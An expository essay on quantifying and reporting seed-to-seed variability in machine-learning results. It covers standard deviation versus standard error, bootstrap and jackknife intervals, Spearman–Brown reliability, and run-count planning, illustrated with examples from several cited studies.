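Suppose five runs put the same two items at distances of 0.74, 0.79, 0.80, 0.83 and 0.89. The average is 0.81, and a paper could print any of the following after it.

| Quantity | Formula | Value | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation across seeds | s = √(Σ(dᵢ − d̄)² / (n − 1)) | ±0.055 | How far does a single run typically lie from the average? |
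| Standard error | s / √n | ±0.025 | How far is this average likely to be from the average of very many runs? |
| 95% interval for the average | 2.78 · s / √n | ±0.069 | Which long-run averages are compatible with these five runs? |
| 95% interval for the next run | 2.78 · s · √(1 + 1/n) | ±0.168 | What distance should someone who trains once more expect? |

The factor 2.78 for five runs comes from the t distribution, which allows for the uncertainty in s, and it falls to 1.96 for large n. With 500 runs, the standard error would shrink to about 0.0025, but the standard deviation would stay near 0.055. An engineer who plans to retrain once and use the result needs the standard deviation or the last row, while a scientist who wants to know what the training procedure produces on average needs the standard error. If a paper reports only "0.81 ± 0.03", the 0.03 could be either the standard deviation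 or the standard error.

Some papers report an interval that doesn't include variation between training runs. In *Generative Embedding Benchmark*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured how much of a picture's content its embedding keeps. For each embedding model, they trained one decoder, always with seed 42. The decoder is a small language model that answers questions about the picture from the embedding alone. They scored each decoder on 900 questions, and the two best embedding models scored 33.2% and 32.9%. To get a 95% interval for the best score, they bootstrapped the questions 10,000 times, redrawing 900 with repeats allowed and recomputing the score each time. The interval ran from 30.2% to 36.3%.

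A bootstrap over questions shows how much the score would change with other questions of the same kind. The trained decoder stays the same, so the interval omits seed variance. The researchers warn that a decoder trained from a different seed could score outside the interval. With 90,000 questions the interval would be about ten times narrower, but retraining could still change the order of the two best models.

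Seed variance can be smaller than the sampling error from a finite test set. Jordan's 60,000 image classifiers had a standard deviation in accuracy of 0.15 percentage points across runs. Resampling the 10,000 test images for one of them would give a standard error of about √(0.944 × 0.056 / 10,000), or 0.23 points. The runs differed by less than this because they were all tested on the same images, and mostly the same images were hard for all of them. Neither figure can therefore be used as an estimate of the other.

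Knopov and Shvai (2026), in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, separate the two sources with a simple model. If every run gets its own fresh test items, the variance of a score averaged over n runs is

(σ² + v) / n,

where σ² is the variance between seeds and v is the variance due to the choice of test items. A larger test set reduces only v, and once v is small, only more runs make the average more precise. When all runs share one test set, as they usually do, more runs also can't remove the luck that the set brings to every run alike.

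An interval that accounts for variation across both participants and seeds has to resample both. *Longer Records, Broader Invariance* (2026) does this for networks that learn from long records of individuals and households, drawing participants and seeds at random together. Resampling only the participants would have made its intervals about a fifth too narrow.

### How uncertain is a standard deviation?

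A standard deviation s computed from a few runs is an estimate of the true standard deviation σ. If the values from n runs follow a normal distribution, (n − 1)s²/σ² follows a chi-squared distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom. The 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of that distribution give a 95% interval for σ. The last column shows this interval for the example's standard deviation of 0.055.

| Runs | 95% interval for the true value, as a multiple of the estimate | If the estimate is 0.055 |
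|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.52 to 6.3 | 0.029 to 0.35 |
| 5 | 0.60 to 2.9 | 0.033 to 0.16 |
| 10 | 0.69 to 1.8 | 0.038 to 0.10 |
| 30 | 0.80 to 1.3 | 0.044 to 0.074 |

A small standard deviation from three runs is weak evidence of stability, because the confidence interval for the true standard deviation extends much further above the estimate than below it. With three runs, the estimate falls below the true value 63% of the time, and below half the true value 22% of the time.

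*CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for reinforcement learning (training by reward), compares the intervals from three seeds and from 20 seeds on each of eight tasks. A standard 95% interval from 20 runs should be about a fifth as wide as one from three runs. On two tasks, the 20-seed interval was instead wider than the three-seed one, because the first three runs happened to agree and the next 17 varied more. On most tasks, though, seeds beyond the fifth narrowed the interval only a little.

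Comparing two standard deviations takes even more runs. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), a study of language models trained on limited text, estimated the standard deviation of the final loss from five runs per setting. It was 0.0082 when both the initial weights and the data order varied, 0.0076 when only the weights varied, and 0.0072 when only the order did. The paper takes this as agreeing with Summers and Dinneen, who found that any one source of randomness produces nearly all the variation. The numbers fit that finding, but the experiment could easily have missed a twofold difference. With five runs per setting, one standard deviation must be about 3.1 times the other before the difference is statistically significant at the 5% level. With 30 runs, a ratio of about 1.45 would be enough.

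All these figures assume a bell curve, and results from real runs can be far from one. In an experiment from *Information Limits of Replay-Free Recurrent State Migration*, which concerns moving a network's internal state to an updated version of the network, one seed accounted for 95.7% of the error summed over all seeds. An average and a standard deviation would not describe any of those runs well. Yang and colleagues report that their ten reward-trained models had a mean accuracy of 96.04% with a standard deviation of 4.15 points. One standard deviation above the mean is 100.2%, which is impossible, so the accuracies must be lopsided, with some runs well below the rest. With ten or fewer runs, a paper can print every value.

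### Ten runs make 45 pairs

Most measures of disagreement compare two runs at a time, so 10 runs give 10 × 9 / 2 = 45 pairs, and 30 runs give 435. The 45 scores aren't independent, because each run appears in nine of them, so dividing their standard deviation by √45 doesn't give a valid standard error for their mean.

Suppose nine of the ten runs agree with one another at 0.8, and the tenth agrees with each of them at only 0.4. The average over all pairs is 0.72. The 45 scores have a standard deviation of 0.162, and dividing by √45 gives a standard error of 0.024. But all the low scores come from one unusual run, and another set of ten might contain no such runs or two.

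The jackknife takes this into account by leaving out one run at a time:

1. Remove a run and average the 36 pairs among the other nine. This gives 0.8 without the unusual run and 0.711 without any other.
2. Repeat this for each run, which gives ten averages.
3. Add up their squared deviations from their own mean, multiply by 9/10 and take the square root.

The result is 0.08, more than three times the naive figure. In general, averaging the scores of the 45 pairs is as precise as averaging between 5 and 45 independent scores. The lower limit applies when each score is just the sum of two numbers, one for each run in the pair, measuring how typical that run is.

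Yang and colleagues used this leave-one-out approach for their ten language models. For the prediction model, the brain maps of two runs correlated at 0.868 on average in the first layer, with a 95% interval from 0.793 to 0.943.

Bootstrapping the runs is an alternative, but drawing with replacement often picks the same run more than once. A run agrees perfectly with its own copy, so the average agreement comes out too high unless pairs of copies are left out.

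Other repeated measurements must also be resampled at the level the conclusion is about. *With the Right Representation, Classical Machine Learning Rivals Deep Models* (2026), a study of how similar mixtures of smells seem to people, trained two versions of a decision-tree model with five seeds on each of five splits of the data. The paper warns against treating the 25 results as independent data sets, since the five splits all come from the same data. Which version did better changed from seed to seed, and their averages were 0.78769 and 0.78787.

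*Memory or a Clock?* (2026) measures the levels separately. It compares two designs of game-playing agent over 30 seeds and splits the variation in their scores into four parts: differences between seeds, differences in difficulty between maps, the tendency of particular seeds to do well on particular maps, and chance within a single game. For a score averaged over S seeds, M maps and R games per map, the variance in such a model is

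σ²(seed)/S + σ²(seed × map)/(S·M) + σ²(game)/(S·M·R) + σ²(map)/M.

Only increasing the number of seeds S reduces the first term. The last term matters only for claims about new maps, because both designs are evaluated on the same maps and the maps' difficulty cancels in a comparison. For a distance between two words, one could replace maps with sampled documents, as in Antoniak and Mimno's experiments.

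### The agreement between two averages

The Spearman–Brown formula estimates how closely two averages of k runs each would agree, and Li and Ni use it to calculate the reliability of an average. Psychologists developed it to work out how much a test's reliability improves when the test is made longer.

Suppose that a share r of the variation among one run's distances is common to all runs, and the rest belongs to that run alone. Two runs then correlate at r. Averaging k runs keeps the common part and divides the variance of the rest by k, so two separate averages of k runs correlate at

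r / (r + (1 − r)/k) = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r).

For the distances between images in the last layer of All-CNN-C, r is about 0.66. Two averages of five runs should therefore correlate at 5 × 0.66 / (1 + 4 × 0.66), or 0.91, compared with the 0.95 that the previous section gave for averages of ten. The formula uses r, not r², which is the 44% of variation that is shared. Using 0.44 would give 0.80 for five runs, which matches neither the correct correlation of 0.91 nor its square, 0.82.

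Solving for k gives the number of runs for a chosen level of agreement R:

k = R(1 − r) / (r(1 − R)).

The table applies this to four results from Mehrer and colleagues and from Yang and colleagues.

| Quantity | Correlation between two runs | Runs for 0.90 | Runs for 0.95 | Runs for 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distances between category centres, All-CNN-C | 0.94 | 1 | 2 | 7 |
| Brain map of the prediction model, first layer | 0.87 | 2 | 3 | 16 |
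| Distances between images, All-CNN-C | 0.66 | 5 | 10 | 51 |
| Brain map of the feedback model, first layer | 0.11 | 71 | 150 | 778 |

The last row is very uncertain. The 95% interval for that correlation was 0.003 to 0.224, so reaching 0.90 could take anywhere from about 32 to about 3,000 runs.

The formula rests on several assumptions:

- The runs are independent and come from the same training procedure.
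- Their distances have about the same spread. Otherwise, the run with the largest distances dominates the average, and each run should be rescaled first.
- The measured r is accurate. It comes from a few runs and a particular set of items, and a more varied set of items usually gives a higher r.

Yang and colleagues provide a way to check the formula by correlating each run's brain map with the average map of the other nine. Under the same assumptions, this correlation should be √(r · r₉), where r₉ is the formula's value for nine runs. For the prediction model, the expected correlation is 0.924 in the first layer and 0.918 in the second. The measured values were 0.925 and 0.919.

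A high value means that a new set of runs would give nearly the same average. The average could still be wrong, because the value doesn't measure errors common to every run. Individual distances may also be unreliable. Two tables of 499,500 distances can correlate at 0.95 while many pairs of images change their order.

### Two studies that measured ensemble size

Banerjee, Marrinan and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring training variability from stochastic optimization using robust nonparametric testing*, looked at how quickly averages of k runs stop changing. They trained 1,600 small image networks to tell vehicles from animals, varying only the seed, and recorded the difference between each network's scores for the two answers on each test image. They averaged the distributions of these differences over 800 networks to make a reference. They then drew ensembles of different sizes from the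 other 800 and averaged the outputs of each ensemble's members.

They compared each ensemble's distribution with the reference in two ways. The classical Kolmogorov–Smirnov test measures the largest gap between two cumulative curves, which show the share of images below each value. All ensembles of 100 or more networks passed it. The researchers consider that test oversensitive, so they built a more tolerant version that can discount a fraction of the test images before comparing. The second column of the table shows how many of 500 random ensembles passed when that fraction was at most 5%. The last column shows how many of 8,000 images the ensemble answered differently from an ensemble of 800 networks.

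| Ensemble size | Ensembles that passed | Accuracy (± standard deviation) | Differing answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 77.2% | 91.85 ± 0.25 | 191 |
| 5 | 89.2% | 92.03 ± 0.18 | 146 |
| 10 | 96.8% | 92.11 ± 0.14 | 104 |
| 30 | 100% | 92.21 ± 0.10 | 63 |
| 100 | 100% | 92.23 ± 0.08 | 39 |
| 200 | 100% | 92.24 ± 0.07 | 29 |

Banerjee and colleagues conclude that five seeds are too few and recommend at least 30. That number depends on their criteria, as does the 100 networks required by the classical test. The classical test becomes stricter in proportion to the square root of the number of test images, so a larger test set would have required more than 100. Ensembles of any size also can't match the reference exactly, because the reference describes single networks, and averaging outputs gave fewer very uncertain and fewer very confident answers than single networks did. For accuracy alone,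 ten networks would have been enough, since adding 190 more raised it by 0.13 points.

The other study used the average of the runs to describe the climate. Hall, Molina and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge-guided machine learning for disentangling Pacific sea surface temperature variability across timescales*, trained autoencoders that compress a monthly map of ocean temperatures into five numbers and reconstruct the map. Three of the numbers mattered, corresponding to patterns that vary over about two years, three to seven years, and a decade or more. The researchers trained 100 copies from different seeds and matched the order and signs of the numbers across copies.

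To see what one number did, they raised and lowered it and compared the reconstructed maps. Half the difference between the two maps is the linear response. They also measured how the response to one number changes with the value of another, which they call state-dependent modulation. To find out how many copies were enough, they followed these steps:

1. Choose an ensemble size m.
2. Draw two groups of m copies with no copy in common.
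3. Average the response maps within each group and correlate the two averages.
4. Repeat this 1,000 times and look at the value that 95% of the correlations exceed.

The linear responses for the two slower patterns were already stable at m = 5, the smallest size tested, and none of the linear responses changed much after ten. The main state-dependent responses needed about 20 copies to stabilize. Most of the others settled before 50, the largest size possible with 100 copies, and some never did. For a later experiment on how well the networks handle years outside their training data, Hall and colleagues used ensembles of five, because the averaged linear responses of five copies nearly always correlated above 0.95 with those of all 100. This number probably doesn't apply to ordinary networks, because the researchers had chosen their design partly for its robustness to the initial weights,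 after tens of thousands of trial fits.

### Why one quantity takes 5 runs and another 50

The standard error of an average over k runs is s/√k, where s is the standard deviation across runs, so reaching a standard error e takes k = (s/e)² runs. The number of runs needed therefore depends on how large the seed noise is relative to the effect one wants to detect.

In the climate networks, the state-dependent response combines six reconstructed maps. Subtracting them cancels most of their content, but the seed noise doesn't cancel in the same way. If the noise in each map were independent, the state-dependent response would have about 1.22 times as much noise as the linear one. If its signal were also a quarter as large as the linear signal, measuring it equally well would take (1.22 × 4)², or about 24, times as many runs.

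Nearest neighbours are hard to identify for the same reason. Suppose the difference between an item's distances to two others averages 0.10 across runs, with a standard deviation of 0.20. The average exceeds two standard errors only after 16 runs. With an average of 0.02 and the same standard deviation, it takes 400 runs. The near-ties that reorder neighbours in graph embeddings are small differences like these. The standard deviation should come from subtracting the two distances within each run, because a run that stretches one often stretches the other.

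*Information Limits of Replay-Free Recurrent State Migration* (2026) compares the errors of two methods in five language models and concludes that neither method is superior on this evidence. One method was better in three models and worse in two. The paired difference in error averaged −2.19 × 10⁻⁴, with a standard deviation of 6.23 × 10⁻⁴. In the same units, the standard error is 6.23/√5 = 2.79. The 95% interval extends 2.78 standard errors on each side of the mean, from −9.92 to 5.54, which includes zero.

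Such a result also doesn't prove that the two are equal. To claim equality, Knopov and Shvai first set a margin, the largest difference that doesn't matter in practice, and then check that the whole 90% interval for the difference lies inside it. They applied this to an earlier study by Knopov, which compared how well two training methods separate familiar from unfamiliar images, using two runs each. The scores differed by 0.006 on a scale where 1 is perfect. With a margin of 0.01, two runs per method would have confirmed equality only about 3% of the time. An 80% chance of confirming it takes 12 runs per method, even if the methods are exactly equal.

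The number of runs needed grows with the square of the standard deviation, so planning from a small pilot is risky. If the true standard deviation is 2.9 times the estimate from five pilot runs, the main experiment needs about eight times as many runs as planned. Knopov and Shvai therefore recommend planning with an upper limit for the standard deviation instead of the pilot estimate.

For a yes-or-no claim, such as "the cat is closer to the dog than to the lion", one can count the runs in which it holds. Even if it holds in all n runs, it might fail in up to 1 − 0.05^(1/n) of future ones, at 95% confidence. This limit is 45% for five runs, 26% for ten and 9.5% for thirty.

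### Misuse of seeds

In *We need to talk about random seeds*, Bethard (2022) read 85 papers on language processing from 2015 to 2021 that mentioned random seeds. He classed 48 of them as using seeds in a risky way. Half of these used a single fixed seed, usually for reproducibility, and the other half compared methods by varying only the seed. He considers it safe to train with several seeds and keep the run that does best on validation data, which is data set aside for such choices.

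That advice is sound for someone who needs one good classifier, provided that a separate test set gives the final score, because the best of ten runs lies about 1.5 standard deviations above the average by luck alone, and the best of 30 about 2. It is riskier for distances, because there is usually no validation score for an arrangement. A historian who trains ten embeddings and keeps the one whose neighbours make most sense is choosing the conclusion as well as the seed. Three seeds can also be too few. *Sequential Bootstrap for Out-of-Bag Error Estimation* (2025), a study of averaged decision models, compared results from three seeds with results from 100 and found that several differences seen with three vanished or changed direction with 100.

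Reporting a single run is defensible for some measurements. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons about training language models with rewards, describes a text-generation speed-up whose performance varied little between prompts and changed by only 1.6 percentage points across settings. A single trained system was enough to estimate its performance to within about two points. According to the same chapter, a single seed cannot support any claim that a method is stable across runs, because testing one network, however thoroughly, cannot show how another would differ.

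The seed can also determine whether a single run gives a statistically significant result. When Yang and colleagues tested their feedback model's ten runs separately, only four showed a statistically significant match with the brain. The prediction model matched in all ten runs and the reward model in none. Adding training data can make a single run less reliable. *A Tale of Two Variances* (2026) describes how the variance between runs can jump at certain training-set sizes in networks that also estimate their own uncertainty.

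Bethard argues that comparing two designs requires varying the learning rate and other settings as well as the seed, because the seed produces only a narrow part of the possible variation. Varying only the seed is enough when the question is the distance between two items under one fixed procedure, but it can't support a general claim such as "neural networks place cats near dogs".

Low variance in accuracy is also not evidence that the arrangement is stable, as the ten runs of All-CNN-C showed. Networks with nearly equal accuracy can even differ in their outputs. Banerjee and colleagues found two networks with accuracies of 91.1% and 91.2%, where one matched the reference distribution after discounting 0.2% of the test images and the other only after discounting 20%. Conversely, a run with an unusual accuracy can have a typical arrangement. The standard deviation to report is therefore that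 of the distance itself.

### What to state about a learned distance

A reader can judge a reported distance only with the following information:

- The layer, the items, the type of distance and any rescaling of the vectors.
- The number of runs, what differed between them (initial weights, data order or the data themselves) and how many runs the researchers discarded, and why.
- Whether the figure comes from one run, an average of distances or an average of aligned vectors. For one run, how the researchers chose it.
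- The average and the standard deviation across seeds, with the label "standard deviation", and every run's value if there are ten or fewer.
- The interval, along with what the researchers resampled to get it: runs, test items, documents or several of these.
- The agreement between runs on the whole set of items, for example the correlation between their RDMs and the neighbour overlap, each next to its chance level.
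- For a claim about which of two items is closer, the number of runs in which it holds.

Most of this fits into two sentences, for example: "In ten runs that differed in initial weights and data order, the cosine distance between 'heart' and 'pain' in the word vectors averaged 0.81 (standard deviation 0.055; 95% interval for the average 0.77 to 0.85). In nine of the ten runs, 'pain' was closer to 'heart' than 'joy' was." From the second sentence, a careful reader would conclude that the order probably holds in most runs, since nine out of ten is compatible with a true share anywhere from about 55% to nearly 100%.
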